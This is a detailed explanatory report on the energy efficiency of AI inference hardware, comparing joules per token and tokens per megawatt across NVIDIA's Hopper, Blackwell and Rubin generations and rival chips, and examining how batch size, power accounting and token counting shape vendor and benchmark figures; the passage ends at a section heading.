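# Energy per token and tokens per megawatt in AI inference, from Hopper to Rubin

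## What do joules per token and tokens per second per megawatt measure?

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Engineers state the energy efficiency of inference in two ways. Joules per token is the electrical energy used for each token (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Tokens per second per megawatt is the rate at which a system produces tokens, divided by the power it draws or reserves. The second measure is useful for estimating how much output a fixed supply of power will yield.

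A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill it reads the whole input at once, and in decode it writes the output one token at a time. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, explains that the two phases load the hardware differently. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so it benefits from using many chips. Decode needs little arithmetic per token but is limited by memory speed, because each new token requires reading through the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, again.

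NVIDIA makes the chips, known as GPUs, on which most of the published figures rest, and it has released them in generations named after scientists. Hopper, whose main product is the H100, dates from 2022. NVIDIA (2024) announced its successor, Blackwell, in March 2024. The Blackwell GPU is the B200, the GB200 joins two of them to a general-purpose processor, and the GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 GPUs are linked so closely that they can work as one. Blackwell Ultra followed in the second half of 2025, with a rack called the GB300 NVL72. NVIDIA (2026) launched Rubin in January 2026. Its rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, and NVIDIA reported in November 2026 that it had shipped. (Documents from 2025 call the same rack NVL144, because NVIDIA was then counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.)

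### The chart from GTC 2025

Tokens per second per megawatt became a prominent measure in March 2025, at NVIDIA's GTC conference. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, built much of the keynote around one chart. The horizontal axis is user speed, the tokens per second that one user receives. The vertical axis is the tokens per second that a one-megawatt datacenter produces for all its users combined. Each system's curve, called its throughput frontier, shows the highest throughput it can reach at each user speed.

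User speed matters more than it used to because reasoning models write at length before they answer. In Huang's demonstration, a reasoning model used more than 8,000 tokens to plan wedding seating, while an older model used 439 and gave a wrong answer. At 100 tokens per second, generating 8,000 tokens takes 80 seconds.

In the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025), Huang gives two points on the Hopper curve. A megawatt of Hopper produces about 100,000 tokens per second when each user receives about 100 tokens per second. It can produce about 2.5 million tokens per second if the operator handles requests in very large batches and "the customer is willing to wait a very long time". Huang said the results came from simulation, so both figures are modelled.

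Turning them into joules takes one division. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so:

joules per token = 1,000,000 / (tokens per second per megawatt)

The heavily batched point comes to 0.4 joules per token, and the fast one to 10. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the conversion works in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. Throughput divided by power is work per unit of time divided by energy per unit of time, so the time cancels, leaving work per unit of energy. The two measures are therefore inverses of each other. Some authors prefer "tokens per watt", which is short for tokens per second per watt.

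The same chip therefore uses 25 times as much energy per token at one end of its curve as at the other. That is as large as the gain Huang claimed in the same keynote for a new generation of hardware. If the throughput consists of output tokens, 100 tokens per second at 10 joules each means the fast end uses a kilowatt for each active user.

### Why batch size moves the figure so much

Batch size is the number of requests a system processes together. In each decode step, the GPU reads the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and the KV cache of each request in the batch from its memory. It then computes one new token for each request and repeats the process.

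The weights are the same for everybody, so one reading of them serves the entire batch. With one request in the batch, that request bears the full cost of the reading, and with a hundred, each bears a hundredth. The KV cache is different. It records one particular conversation, nobody else can use it, and the time spent reading caches grows with every request added. The time for a step is therefore the weight-reading time plus the batch size times the cache-reading time per request. Divide by the batch size to get the time per token, multiply by power, and the result is:

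energy per token = power × (weight-reading time / batch size + cache-reading time per request)

*The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to Llama-3.1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, spread over eight H100s. Reading the weights takes 6.72 milliseconds. With a context (input and output so far) of about 8,000 tokens, the paper's results imply that reading each request's cache takes about 0.14 milliseconds. A request alone in its batch gets a token every 6.9 milliseconds, or about 146 per second, with nearly all of that time spent reading weights. With 128 requests, the most that fit in memory at that length, a step takes 24.5 milliseconds and each user gets about 41 tokens per second. Each GPU draws about 300 watts in the first case and 583 in the second. The larger batch therefore nearly doubles power but cuts energy per token about 18-fold, while each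 user's speed falls less than fourfold. Measurements on real systems show changes in the same direction, though usually smaller ones.

Two things limit the gains from batching. The first is the cache term, which does not shrink as the batch grows and already accounts for almost three quarters of the time per token at 128 requests. The second is memory capacity. Doubling the context doubles the size of each cache, so half as many requests fit. The GPU still takes as long to read a full memory, and draws nearly the same power at all but the smallest batches, but it produces half as many tokens. Chen and colleagues calculate that a fully loaded H100 holds 512 requests at a context of 2,000 tokens but only 8 at 128,000, and that tokens per watt are about 40 times lower at the longer context.

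These calculations use published power measurements and involved no new experiments. Their ratios are more trustworthy than their absolute values, because the model appears to compare the output of eight GPUs with the power draw of one. That would make every figure eight times too favorable without changing the ratios.

On the version of the Blackwell curve that NVIDIA (2025) annotated in its slides, the batch size likewise falls from 3,072 at the high-throughput end to 2 at the fast end. Other settings also change along the curve, such as how the operator divides the model among GPUs.

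The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It covers decode only, so the energy of prefill is missing, which matters for long inputs and short answers.
- It assumes that memory is always the bottleneck. In a large enough batch the arithmetic takes over, and further batching stops helping.
- It ignores the time GPUs spend exchanging data. This omission hurts most for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token and must send every token to the right part. Chen and colleagues put the advantage of one such model over Llama-3.1-70B at about five times without that traffic, and at about 1.5 times if it adds 10 milliseconds to a step.
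- It takes a full batch for granted. A real service has quiet hours, and a GPU that is waiting for work still draws power.

### Where the power is counted

A joules-per-token figure also depends on which equipment it includes. The narrowest measurement covers only the accelerators' energy, as recorded by the GPUs' own sensors. A wider one adds the rest of the server, including its CPUs, memory and networking. The widest covers the whole facility, including cooling and power-delivery losses.

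Server energy is usually converted to facility energy using power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the ratio of total facility power to the power that reaches the computing equipment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the public inference benchmark InferenceX, explains in its glossary entry *Power usage effectiveness* that a PUE of 1.5 means overhead equal to half the computing load, and that modern AI facilities push toward 1.1 and below. Multiplying a chip-level figure by PUE understates facility energy, because PUE applies to the power used by the whole server, and the GPUs use only part of that. Chung and colleagues, who count GPU energy alone, estimate that accelerators use 50 to 70 per cent of datacenter power. On that estimate, 0.4 joules at the chip corresponds to between 0.57 and 0.8 joules at the facility.

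NVIDIA appears to count power for the whole facility when it reports tokens per megawatt. In its slides, a 100-megawatt datacenter holds 45,000 H100s, or about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, but the H100's thermal design power, the sustained draw it is designed for, is 700 watts. Dividing the same output by 700 watts per GPU would give about three times as many tokens per megawatt.

Provisioned power is the facility power reserved for a system, whether or not the system uses it. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* defines that measure per provisioned megawatt at the utility connection, and describes the denominator as a capacity model, distinct from measured power. InferenceX reports one figure for joules per token based on provisioned power and another based on the GPUs' sensors. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the two are "not interchangeable".

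The gap between reserved and metered power is widest when batches are small. Chen and colleagues cite measurements in which a GPU draws about 43 per cent of its design power when serving one request and about 86 per cent with a large batch. The reserved power is the same in both cases. If NVIDIA normalised its chart by reserved power, as the phrase "one megawatt data center" suggests, then the 10 joules at the fast end include energy that was reserved but not used, and the two Hopper points differ by less than 25-fold in metered electricity. Reserved power is the appropriate basis for a developer planning around a fixed grid connection, while metered energy is appropriate for estimating an electricity bill or carbon emissions.

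### Which tokens count

Analysts also choose which tokens to count. Chung and colleagues divide energy by the tokens a model generates. SemiAnalysis counts both input and output tokens when it compares Rubin with earlier chips per megawatt. The electricity used is the same either way, so the two figures differ more as the share of input tokens in a workload grows.

Tokens per second per megawatt depends on whether input tokens are counted along with output tokens. One workload in NVIDIA's slides has 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so counting both makes the system look 1.5 times as efficient as counting output alone. Another has 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, which raises the factor to five. NVIDIA labels the axis only "TPS / MW", without specifying which tokens are counted.

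Counting input tokens is defensible, since processing them takes work. But an input token takes much less energy than an output token, because prefill processes the whole input together. It takes even less when the system has kept the KV cache from an earlier turn and can skip reprocessing it. This is normal for coding agents, which return to the same long context repeatedly, and SemiAnalysis advertises cache hit rates above 95 per cent for its agent benchmark. At that rate, the total number of input tokens is at least twenty times the number the system processes afresh.

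Put the boundary and the token count together and a single run can yield very different numbers. Suppose that the GPUs use 1 joule per output token on the workload of 32,000 in and 8,000 out, and that they account for 50 to 70 per cent of the facility's energy:

| Energy counted | Per output token | Per token, input included |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 1 J | 0.2 J |
| Whole facility | 1.4 to 2 J | 0.29 to 0.4 J |

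The highest figure is ten times the lowest, and nothing about the hardware, the software or the users has changed.

### What makes two figures comparable

Uptime Institute, a datacenter advisory organisation, notes in *The problem with energy per token* (2026) that an AI cluster's output can vary greatly with its configuration and use. It first raises this as a problem with raw power consumption, which is a poor measure of useful work. It grants that energy per token is an attempt to do better, with a common unit that converts readily into cost and carbon. But energy per token has the same problem, because the output it divides by still varies with configuration.

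I think this rules out quoting joules per token as a fixed property of a chip, like its weight. It is a much weaker objection to comparisons made under the same conditions.

To compare figures, readers need to know the model and its number format (such as 8-bit or 4-bit), the serving software and its date, the input and output lengths, and the share of input that came from cache. They also need the user speed or, better, the whole frontier across user speeds. Finally, they need to know which tokens were counted, which equipment was included, and whether the power was provisioned or measured.

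SemiAnalysis follows most of this. It compares systems at the same user speed, meaning the speed that the slower-served requests still get, and it estimates between measured points but never beyond the range it tested. It also tells readers who quote a ratio to include the labels for software, number format, caching and the division of work among GPUs. Without their user speeds, Huang's two Hopper points would look like measurements of two different chips.

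## How much more output per megawatt do newer chips deliver?

NVIDIA's multiples for one generation over another run from about 10 to 50. At GTC 2025 the company put the GB200 NVL72 at 25 times the H100 for the same power, and at 40 times for reasoning models. In 2026 it claimed up to 50 times for the GB300 over Hopper, then up to 10 and up to 30 times for Rubin over Blackwell. The conditions differ from claim to claim:

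| Date | Comparison | Conditions | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GB200 NVL72 over H100 | Models that answer without reasoning | 25 |
| March 2025 | GB200 NVL72 over H100 | Reasoning models | 40 |
| 2026 | GB300 NVL72 over Hopper | Best case | Up to 50 |
| July 2026 | Rubin over GB200 NVL72 | DeepSeek R1, about 150 tokens per second per user, GB200 running 2025 software | 10 |
| August 2026 | GB300 NVL72 over Hopper | DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | Up to 15 |
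| August 2026 | Rubin over GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | Up to 30 |
| November 2026 | Rubin over GB300 NVL72 | Kimi K3, agents, at least 50 tokens per second per user | Over 10 |

DeepSeek and Kimi are Chinese mixture-of-experts models that anyone can download, which makes them convenient for benchmarks.

The GB300's advantage over Hopper varies widely with the model and the test. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, gives NVIDIA's figure of 15 times Hopper's output per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt on the GB300, about 24 times the 2,600 on the H200, a Hopper chip.

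Part of the spread comes from how much engineers have optimized software for the older chip. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, Hopper performs poorly on Kimi K3 because nobody has written the kernels (low-level GPU routines) it needs for that model. By contrast, Hopper ran DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept tuning the software.

### Checking the keynote figures

Lockwood read both curves off the 2025 chart at the same user speed. At that speed, a megawatt of Hopper produces about 2 million tokens per second, and a megawatt of GB200 NVL72 produces about 9.2 million, or 4.6 times as many. Energy per token falls from 0.5 joules to 0.11.

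According to Lockwood, NVIDIA got the 25 and the 40 by multiplying the two axes together, which produces a "goofy metric" of tokens per second squared per user-megawatt. A system that produced five times as many tokens per megawatt, and delivered them to each user five times as fast, would score 25 on that metric while producing only five times as many tokens from the same power. Squaring Lockwood's own ratio of 4.6 gives about 21, compared with NVIDIA's 25.

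This is plausible, but a 25-fold gain in throughput alone is also possible at some user speeds. Huang's fast Hopper point was 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt. For a 25-fold gain, Blackwell would need to reach 2.5 million at the same user speed, well under the 9.2 million it reaches elsewhere on its curve. The figure of 25 would then be a real throughput ratio, measured where Hopper does worst.

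NVIDIA's comparison of two 100-megawatt datacenters is harder to defend. It gives 300 million tokens per second for the H100s, and the reported figure for the GB200 NVL72 is 12 billion. That is 3 million tokens per second per megawatt for Hopper and 120 million for Blackwell. The Hopper figure is close to the top of the 2025 curve, but the Blackwell figure is 13 times what Lockwood read off the chart. Since 12 billion is exactly 40 times 300 million, someone may have wrongly applied the reasoning multiple to Hopper's highest throughput.

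In its 2026 keynote, NVIDIA gave output per gigawatt instead, rising from 2 million tokens per second to 700 million. That is a rise from 2,000 to 700,000 tokens per second per megawatt, or a fall from 500 joules per token to 1.4. The starting figure is 50 times lower than Huang's fast Hopper point from the year before and 1,250 times lower than his heavily batched one, which was 2.5 million. Even the final figure is below that heavily batched point. The figures in the two keynotes must therefore be for very different models or user speeds, so the 350-fold rise cannot be compared with the 2025 multiples.

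### InferenceX

InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched as InferenceMAX, is a benchmark that runs each combination of chip, model, number format and serving software at many different loads and plots throughput per GPU against speed per user. SemiAnalysis divides the throughput by its own estimates of provisioned power or total cost. Tom's Hardware reports that the suite runs nightly, so its charts reflect software changes.

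The original tests used fixed input and output lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including their tool calls, sub-agents and contexts of up to a million tokens. The suite uses more than 1,000 chips and about 2 megawatts. SemiAnalysis publishes the logs, checks the accuracy of the model's output at every point, and mostly uses software that customers can download.

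Chip makers help tune the entries, however, which affects the results. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that NVIDIA had engineers and AI agents work through nights and weekends after a Google chip beat the GB300 on one model. An InferenceX result therefore reflects both the chip and the software available for it at the time.

### Rubin against Blackwell

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, published the first measurements of Rubin in July 2026. It ran DeepSeek R1 on a Vera Rubin NVL72 and reported 10 times the tokens per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72.

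Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, set out the conditions. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. CoreWeave counted only output tokens, but charged them with the power of the prefill GPUs as well as the decode GPUs. It used FP4 and the main serving optimisations on both systems. The Rubin rack was an engineering sample, and the GB200 results dated from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues, who had not verified the measurements themselves, recalculated their own July 2026 results on the same basis and compared those with Rubin:

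| User speed, tokens per second | Rubin over GB200, 2025 software | Rubin over GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low, up to 100 | Under 3 at the lowest speeds | About 2 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4 |

CoreWeave's tenfold gain is the largest in the comparison with the old software. A buyer choosing between racks in July 2026 would have gotten about twice the output per megawatt from Rubin at ordinary chat speeds, and about four times as much for a fast service.

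The 5.4 needs more care. The GB300's frontier ends near 300 tokens per second per user, and its last point is barely usable, with very small batches and little total output. Dividing by a number that is heading for zero gives a ratio that can grow as large as one likes. Rubin's own output is falling too at these speeds, only more slowly. Ibarra and colleagues say that the lead peaks at around 200 and then narrows, before the GB300's collapse inflates it. (Their introduction attaches the 5.4 to the GB200, which cannot serve the model at that speed at all.)

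Rubin also uses more energy per token at higher speeds. It produces 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second per user and 70,703 at 350, or about 10 and 14 joules per token.

The same analysis implies that each Rubin GPU needs about 1.4 times as much power reserved for it as a GB300. At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produces 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt and about 5 times as many per dollar. Each Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much to own and run, so it produces about 7.6 times as many tokens. Dividing 7.6 by 5.4 gives the estimate of 1.4.

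### Later Rubin results

In August 2026 Koparkar reported that NVIDIA had measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt for Rubin, on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA used the AgentX workload but ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. Long agent sessions should favour Rubin, as Ibarra and colleagues had predicted, because they need its larger, faster memory. But "up to" means the figure comes from the point on the curve most favourable to Rubin, and here too the ratio would be very large at the end where the GB300 can barely keep up.

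The November results from MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 permit a closer look. MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the Endpoints test measures a complete service as its users meet it. NVIDIA reports over 10 times the throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user including the wait for the first token. The underlying figures are:

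| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Joules per token | 2.4 | 27 |

The ratio is 11. But the GB300 was handling one request per GPU, against 32 on Rubin, so it was again near the fast end of its curve, where batching saves almost nothing. The gap would probably shrink at a lower user speed. Rubin also served its users more slowly, and they waited longer for their first token, 4.7 seconds against 2.3 on the GB300.

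The power figures are also odd. They come to 3.15 kilowatts per Rubin GPU and 1.25 per GB300, a ratio of 2.5, but the SemiAnalysis data imply a ratio of about 1.4. At that ratio, the same run would put Rubin ahead by a factor of about 20. NVIDIA calls the power "provisioned" in its text and "operating" in its footnote. MLCommons has verified the GB300 results, but the Rubin results are still provisional.

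At the other end of the curve, where operators care only about total output, the gain looks much smaller. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Rubin was 95 per cent faster than the GB300 in September's round of the older MLPerf test, which ranks systems by speed, not energy use. Rubin draws 1.4 times as much power, so if the test compared equal numbers of GPUs, it delivers about 1.4 times as much output per megawatt.

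### Where the gains come from

Serving software is the easiest cause to isolate because the July analysis covers the GB200 at two dates. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's cost per token a little over 2 times lower than the 2025 GB200's at low speeds, nearly 8 times lower at 150 tokens per second per user, and 5 times lower at 200. Against the July 2026 GB200, Rubin's cost is about 1.5 times lower at speeds up to 100 and 3 times lower at 200. Both comparisons use the same hardware at the same hourly cost, so dividing the first ratio by the second gives the software gain, which is about 1.4 times at low speeds and 1.7 times at 200. At 150, the second ratio must lie between 1.5 and 3, so the software gain is between 2.7 and 5.3 times.

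So a year of software improvements on an unchanged GB200 accounts for roughly a factor of 3 to 5 of CoreWeave's tenfold gain, leaving a factor of 2 to 4 for the new rack. These are estimates from rounded figures. The older results came from CoreWeave and the newer ones from SemiAnalysis, so some of the difference between them may reflect who did the tuning.

Software made a similarly large difference in other tests. The Decoder reports a 2.7-fold gain for NVIDIA from software alone in the April 2026 MLPerf round, and HardverFokusz.hu reports a further gain of up to 1.6-fold by September. Software can also raise the maximum speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that a single B200 server running an unusual program called TileRT reaches 500 tokens per second per user on the model GLM-5, about three times the speed of a GB300 NVL72 with ordinary software.

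The chip itself contributes mainly through memory. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's memory bandwidth at 2.8 times that of Blackwell Ultra, and its FP8 and FP4 arithmetic speed at twice Blackwell's. Memory speed usually limits decode, so 2.8 times the bandwidth for 1.4 times the power should give about twice the tokens per megawatt, which is what the July comparison found at speeds up to 100. Memory capacity also matters. In AgentX tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300 could hold a KV cache of about 43 million tokens and the B200 one of 22 million. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 could fetch 91 per cent of earlier context from its GPU memory while serving 384 sessions, compared with 73 per cent for the B200 while serving 196.

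Both systems in CoreWeave's test used FP4, so it explains none of Rubin's lead there. It helps explain the lead over Hopper, which has no FP4 arithmetic and typically runs in FP8. NVIDIA's FP4 format takes about 4.5 bits per weight, including its scaling factors, so the GPU reads weights nearly 1.8 times as fast as in FP8. Koparkar says that this does not reduce output quality. Shan and colleagues disagree, and treat the loss of accuracy as a disadvantage for NVIDIA when they compare its FP4 results with Google's FP8 results. Rubin can compress weights further, to about 3.1 bits each, but NVIDIA has not yet shown how that affects a model's answers in practice.

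Linking 72 GPUs in one rack helps most with large mixture-of-experts models. The operator can spread a model's parts over many GPUs, so each GPU holds fewer weights and reads them for more users at a time. On MiniMax M3, however, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput for their cost than the linked GB200 and GB300 racks. Nobody had tuned the kernels for spreading that model widely, and the software that assigns requests to GPUs had become a bottleneck.

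Better cooling can add only a little to output per megawatt. Rubin accepts coolant at 45 degrees Celsius, so a datacenter designed for it can do without chillers. Ibarra and colleagues assumed the same PUE for all the liquid-cooled systems, so their ratios leave this advantage out. Even cutting PUE from 1.5 to 1.1 would raise output per megawatt by only 36 per cent. NVIDIA also advertises power management that fits up to 40 per cent more GPUs into the same supply, which would raise output per provisioned megawatt without necessarily reducing the electricity used for each token.

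These factors are not independent, so it would be wrong to multiply them together. In the Llama-3.1-70B example from the previous section, halving the size of the weights nearly halves the energy per token for a single request. With 128 requests at once, the weights already account for only a small part of the energy per token, so the same change saves only about 14 per cent. Smaller weights also free memory for more requests, but serving those requests may take a bigger rack or better software. Each factor's share of the gain depends on the speed per user and the order in which the changes are introduced.

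### Chips from other makers

Comparisons between NVIDIA and its rivals are mostly in dollars, but in an earlier version of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis found that NVIDIA's GPUs needed much less provisioned energy per token than AMD's across all workloads. AMD has since released the MI455X. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports AMD's claim of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1, up to 30 per cent above Rubin's published result. That figure comes from the MLPerf test that counts only total output, and it is per GPU, so it doesn't show how much output the chip delivers per megawatt.

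AMD's position also depends heavily on software. Quilici and colleagues found NVIDIA more than 20 times ahead on Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user when both used the same serving program. On part of the curve for Kimi K3, AMD's older MI355X beat the GB300 NVL72 on performance per dollar when it ran AMD's own serving program.

The per-dollar results for Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 can't be converted into tokens per megawatt, because a chip that is cheap to buy can deliver more tokens per dollar while using more electricity per token. TPUv7 did well in its first outside tests. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) found that it delivered up to 50 per cent better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300, with all three chips using FP8. On AgentX in November, Shan and colleagues measured 1.2 to 2.7 times the tokens per dollar of the B200,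 B300 and MI355X on GLM-5.2, also in FP8, although NVIDIA's chips still did better than TPUv7 when they used FP4. Later that month, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 performed better per dollar than every accelerator except Rubin, across the whole curve.

OpenAI claims that its Jalapeño chip beat the GB300 on both power efficiency and response speed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*). OpenAI ran the tests itself and chose to compare Jalapeño with the GB300, which Rubin was already replacing. SemiAnalysis has since added Jalapeño to InferenceX.

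The list of systems that SemiAnalysis gave for InferenceX in late November 2026 doesn't include Groq or Cerebras, two companies known for very fast inference. Groq's chip is no longer a rival product. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes how NVIDIA absorbed the business in a $20 billion deal, and NVIDIA now includes a Groq processor in the Rubin platform. Cerebras serves models for OpenAI.

These chips lack a shared energy test. MLPerf Endpoints could become one, since its results list power alongside throughput and speed per user. MLCommons says AMD, Intel, Google and NVIDIA submitted results to the demonstration version in March 2026.

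## How much energy do a token and a whole answer use when measured?

Most of the multiples in the previous section rest on provisioned power or on chip makers' own tests. In January 2026, Chung and colleagues, of the ML.ENERGY Initiative at the University of Michigan, published readings from GPU energy counters. They ran 46 models on seven tasks, in 1,858 configurations, on servers with H100 or B200 GPUs. The language models ran in vLLM, an open-source serving program. For each model, they waited until the batch was full, then divided the energy the GPUs used by the number of tokens generated. The results therefore measure GPU energy under a steady, full load.

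### The B200 against the H100

To compare the two chips fairly, Chung and colleagues limited the typical delay between tokens and chose each chip's lowest-energy configuration within that limit. They used limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds, which correspond to at least 20, 10 and 4 tokens per second for each user.

The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, and the median saving was 35 per cent, which means about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. The median saving was 15 per cent for models that generate images and 4 per cent for those that generate video.

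The spread around the median is wide. At best, the B200 used 82 per cent less energy per token than the H100, on the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B, a large mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Memory probably explains much of this saving, since each B200 has 180 gigabytes and each H100 has 80. In a 16-bit format, the model's weights take up about 470 of the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s, which leaves little room for KV caches and keeps batches small.

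At worst, the B200 used 53 per cent more energy. Its losses came mainly under the tightest limit, where spreading the work over more of the older chips paid off. On the smaller Qwen 3 30B, two H100s could meet the 50-millisecond limit with a batch of 128, while a single B200 could manage only 64. (The paper describes this case as 53 per cent less energy on the H100s, which would be a bigger gap than its own stated range allows.)

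Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. This is much less than the 18-fold saving that Chen and colleagues calculated for increasing the batch from one request to 128, but more than the typical saving from replacing an H100 with a B200. Adding a GPU sometimes allows a larger batch. One H100 running GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had memory for only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s had room for 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68 per cent. Adding a second B200 did not bring a similar saving, because one B200 already had room for 3,072 requests.

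The effect of number formats also depends on the batch. Chung and colleagues compared FP8 with a 16-bit format on the same models:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy with FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | 30% more |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | 1% more |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | 11% less |

FP8 arithmetic is faster, but the GPU has to do extra work converting numbers into and out of the format. With only a few requests, there is too little arithmetic for the faster speed to offset that extra work.

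### Why 1.5 and not 25

The speed at which each user receives tokens probably explains most of the gap between this result and NVIDIA's multiples of 25 to 50. NVIDIA's largest ratios tend to come from speeds at which the older chip can barely keep up. Chung and colleagues required at most 20 tokens per second, and an H100 can still fill large batches at that speed.

Speed can't explain the whole difference, because Lockwood's ratio was still 4.6 at equal user speed. That comparison involved a rack of 72 linked GPUs, while Chung and colleagues used servers of up to eight. They also ran most models in a 16-bit format, using FP8 only where the developer had released the model that way, so the B200's FP4 arithmetic could contribute little. Their median includes many small models that fit comfortably on one H100 and gain little from a bigger chip. On Qwen 3 235B, which is closer to the models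 NVIDIA tends to test, the saving of 82 per cent means 5.6 times as many tokens per joule, slightly more than Lockwood's ratio.

Counting more than the chips' own energy could increase the B200's advantage over the H100, but the ratio stays below 5 even under assumptions that strongly favour the B200. Suppose that GPUs took 50 per cent of facility power in the H100 datacenter and 70 per cent in the B200 one, the ends of the range Chung and colleagues give. Counting the whole facility would then raise the ratio from 1.5 to a little over 2. Counting the power reserved for each chip, rather than the power it draws, could double the ratio again if the H100 ran small batches and used half as large a share of its reserved power as the B200 did.

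All of these results come from one version of vLLM, and serving software changes quickly. ML.ENERGY's follow-up, *Energy Improvements Over Time* (February 2026), analyses how a year of software optimisation improved energy use for the same model on the same hardware. Older chips also benefit from such optimisation, so it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between generations.

### Metering the whole system

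GPU counters don't measure the energy used by the rest of the server. MLPerf Power, the energy branch of the MLPerf benchmarks, was designed to include it. Submitters connect the system to a power analyser from an approved list, run a standard workload to a set level of accuracy, and report performance and power together. MLCommons calls it a myth that metering only the machine-learning components is enough. The paper *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, from tiny battery-powered devices to datacenter machines.

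Few organisations still submit power measurements to MLPerf Inference. In the April 2023 round, nearly half of the 25 participating organisations measured power (MLCommons, *MLPerf Inference Delivers Power Efficiency and Performance Gains*, 2023). By August 2024 there were 31 power results from three systems (insideHPC, *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, 2024). The September 2025 round had two power submissions, one from Lenovo for a datacenter system and one from GATEOverflow for an edge device (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025). For September 2026, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives only throughput, which is up to 3.7 times as high for Rubin as for the GB300.

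NVIDIA reports that Rubin delivers 5 to 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on the three agent workloads of MLPerf Endpoints, but these figures are based on provisioned power rather than metered power.

MLPerf Power is the only scheme here that measures the whole system's energy use under rules that everyone has to follow. But as Chung and colleagues point out, it covers only a small set of models and tasks, so it cannot show how much batch size, model design or answer length affects energy use.

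### From *Power Hungry Processing* to the AI Energy Score

Researchers outside the chip industry started by measuring how much energy different kinds of AI task use. For *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell ran 88 models on ten tasks, with 1,000 queries for each, on NVIDIA's A100, the chip before Hopper. On average, 1,000 queries took about 2 watt-hours for classifying text, 47 for generating text and 2,900 for generating images. The generated texts were very short by current standards, which is one reason 0.047 watt-hours per query looks so low today.

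Luccioni and Strubell also co-wrote *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025), which used more realistic mixtures of input length, output length and batch size. It found that well-chosen optimisations could cut total energy by up to 73 per cent compared with an unoptimised setup.

The AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, carries on the approach of the 2024 study. It lists GPU energy per 1,000 queries and gives each model a star rating within its class. In the results from December 2025, five small models appear twice, once for ordinary text generation and once for what appears to be a reasoning task:

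| Model | Text generation, Wh per query | Apparent reasoning task, Wh per query |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.012 | 0.55 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.018 | 9.5 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 0.034 | 11.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.018 | 12.8 |

The increase ranges from 46-fold to about 700-fold. The direction is believable, but the absolute values are a poor guide to a commercial service's energy use. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters, yet its 12.8 watt-hours is about 20 times what Chung and colleagues measured for a reasoning answer from a model ten times its size. This is surely largely because Hugging Face fixes the batch size at 1, which Chung and colleagues object leaves the GPU mostly idle and inflates the result. Using the same batch size for every model does make them comparable, so the leaderboard's ranking is still useful to somebody who will run one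 alone on a GPU.

### What a chatbot query uses

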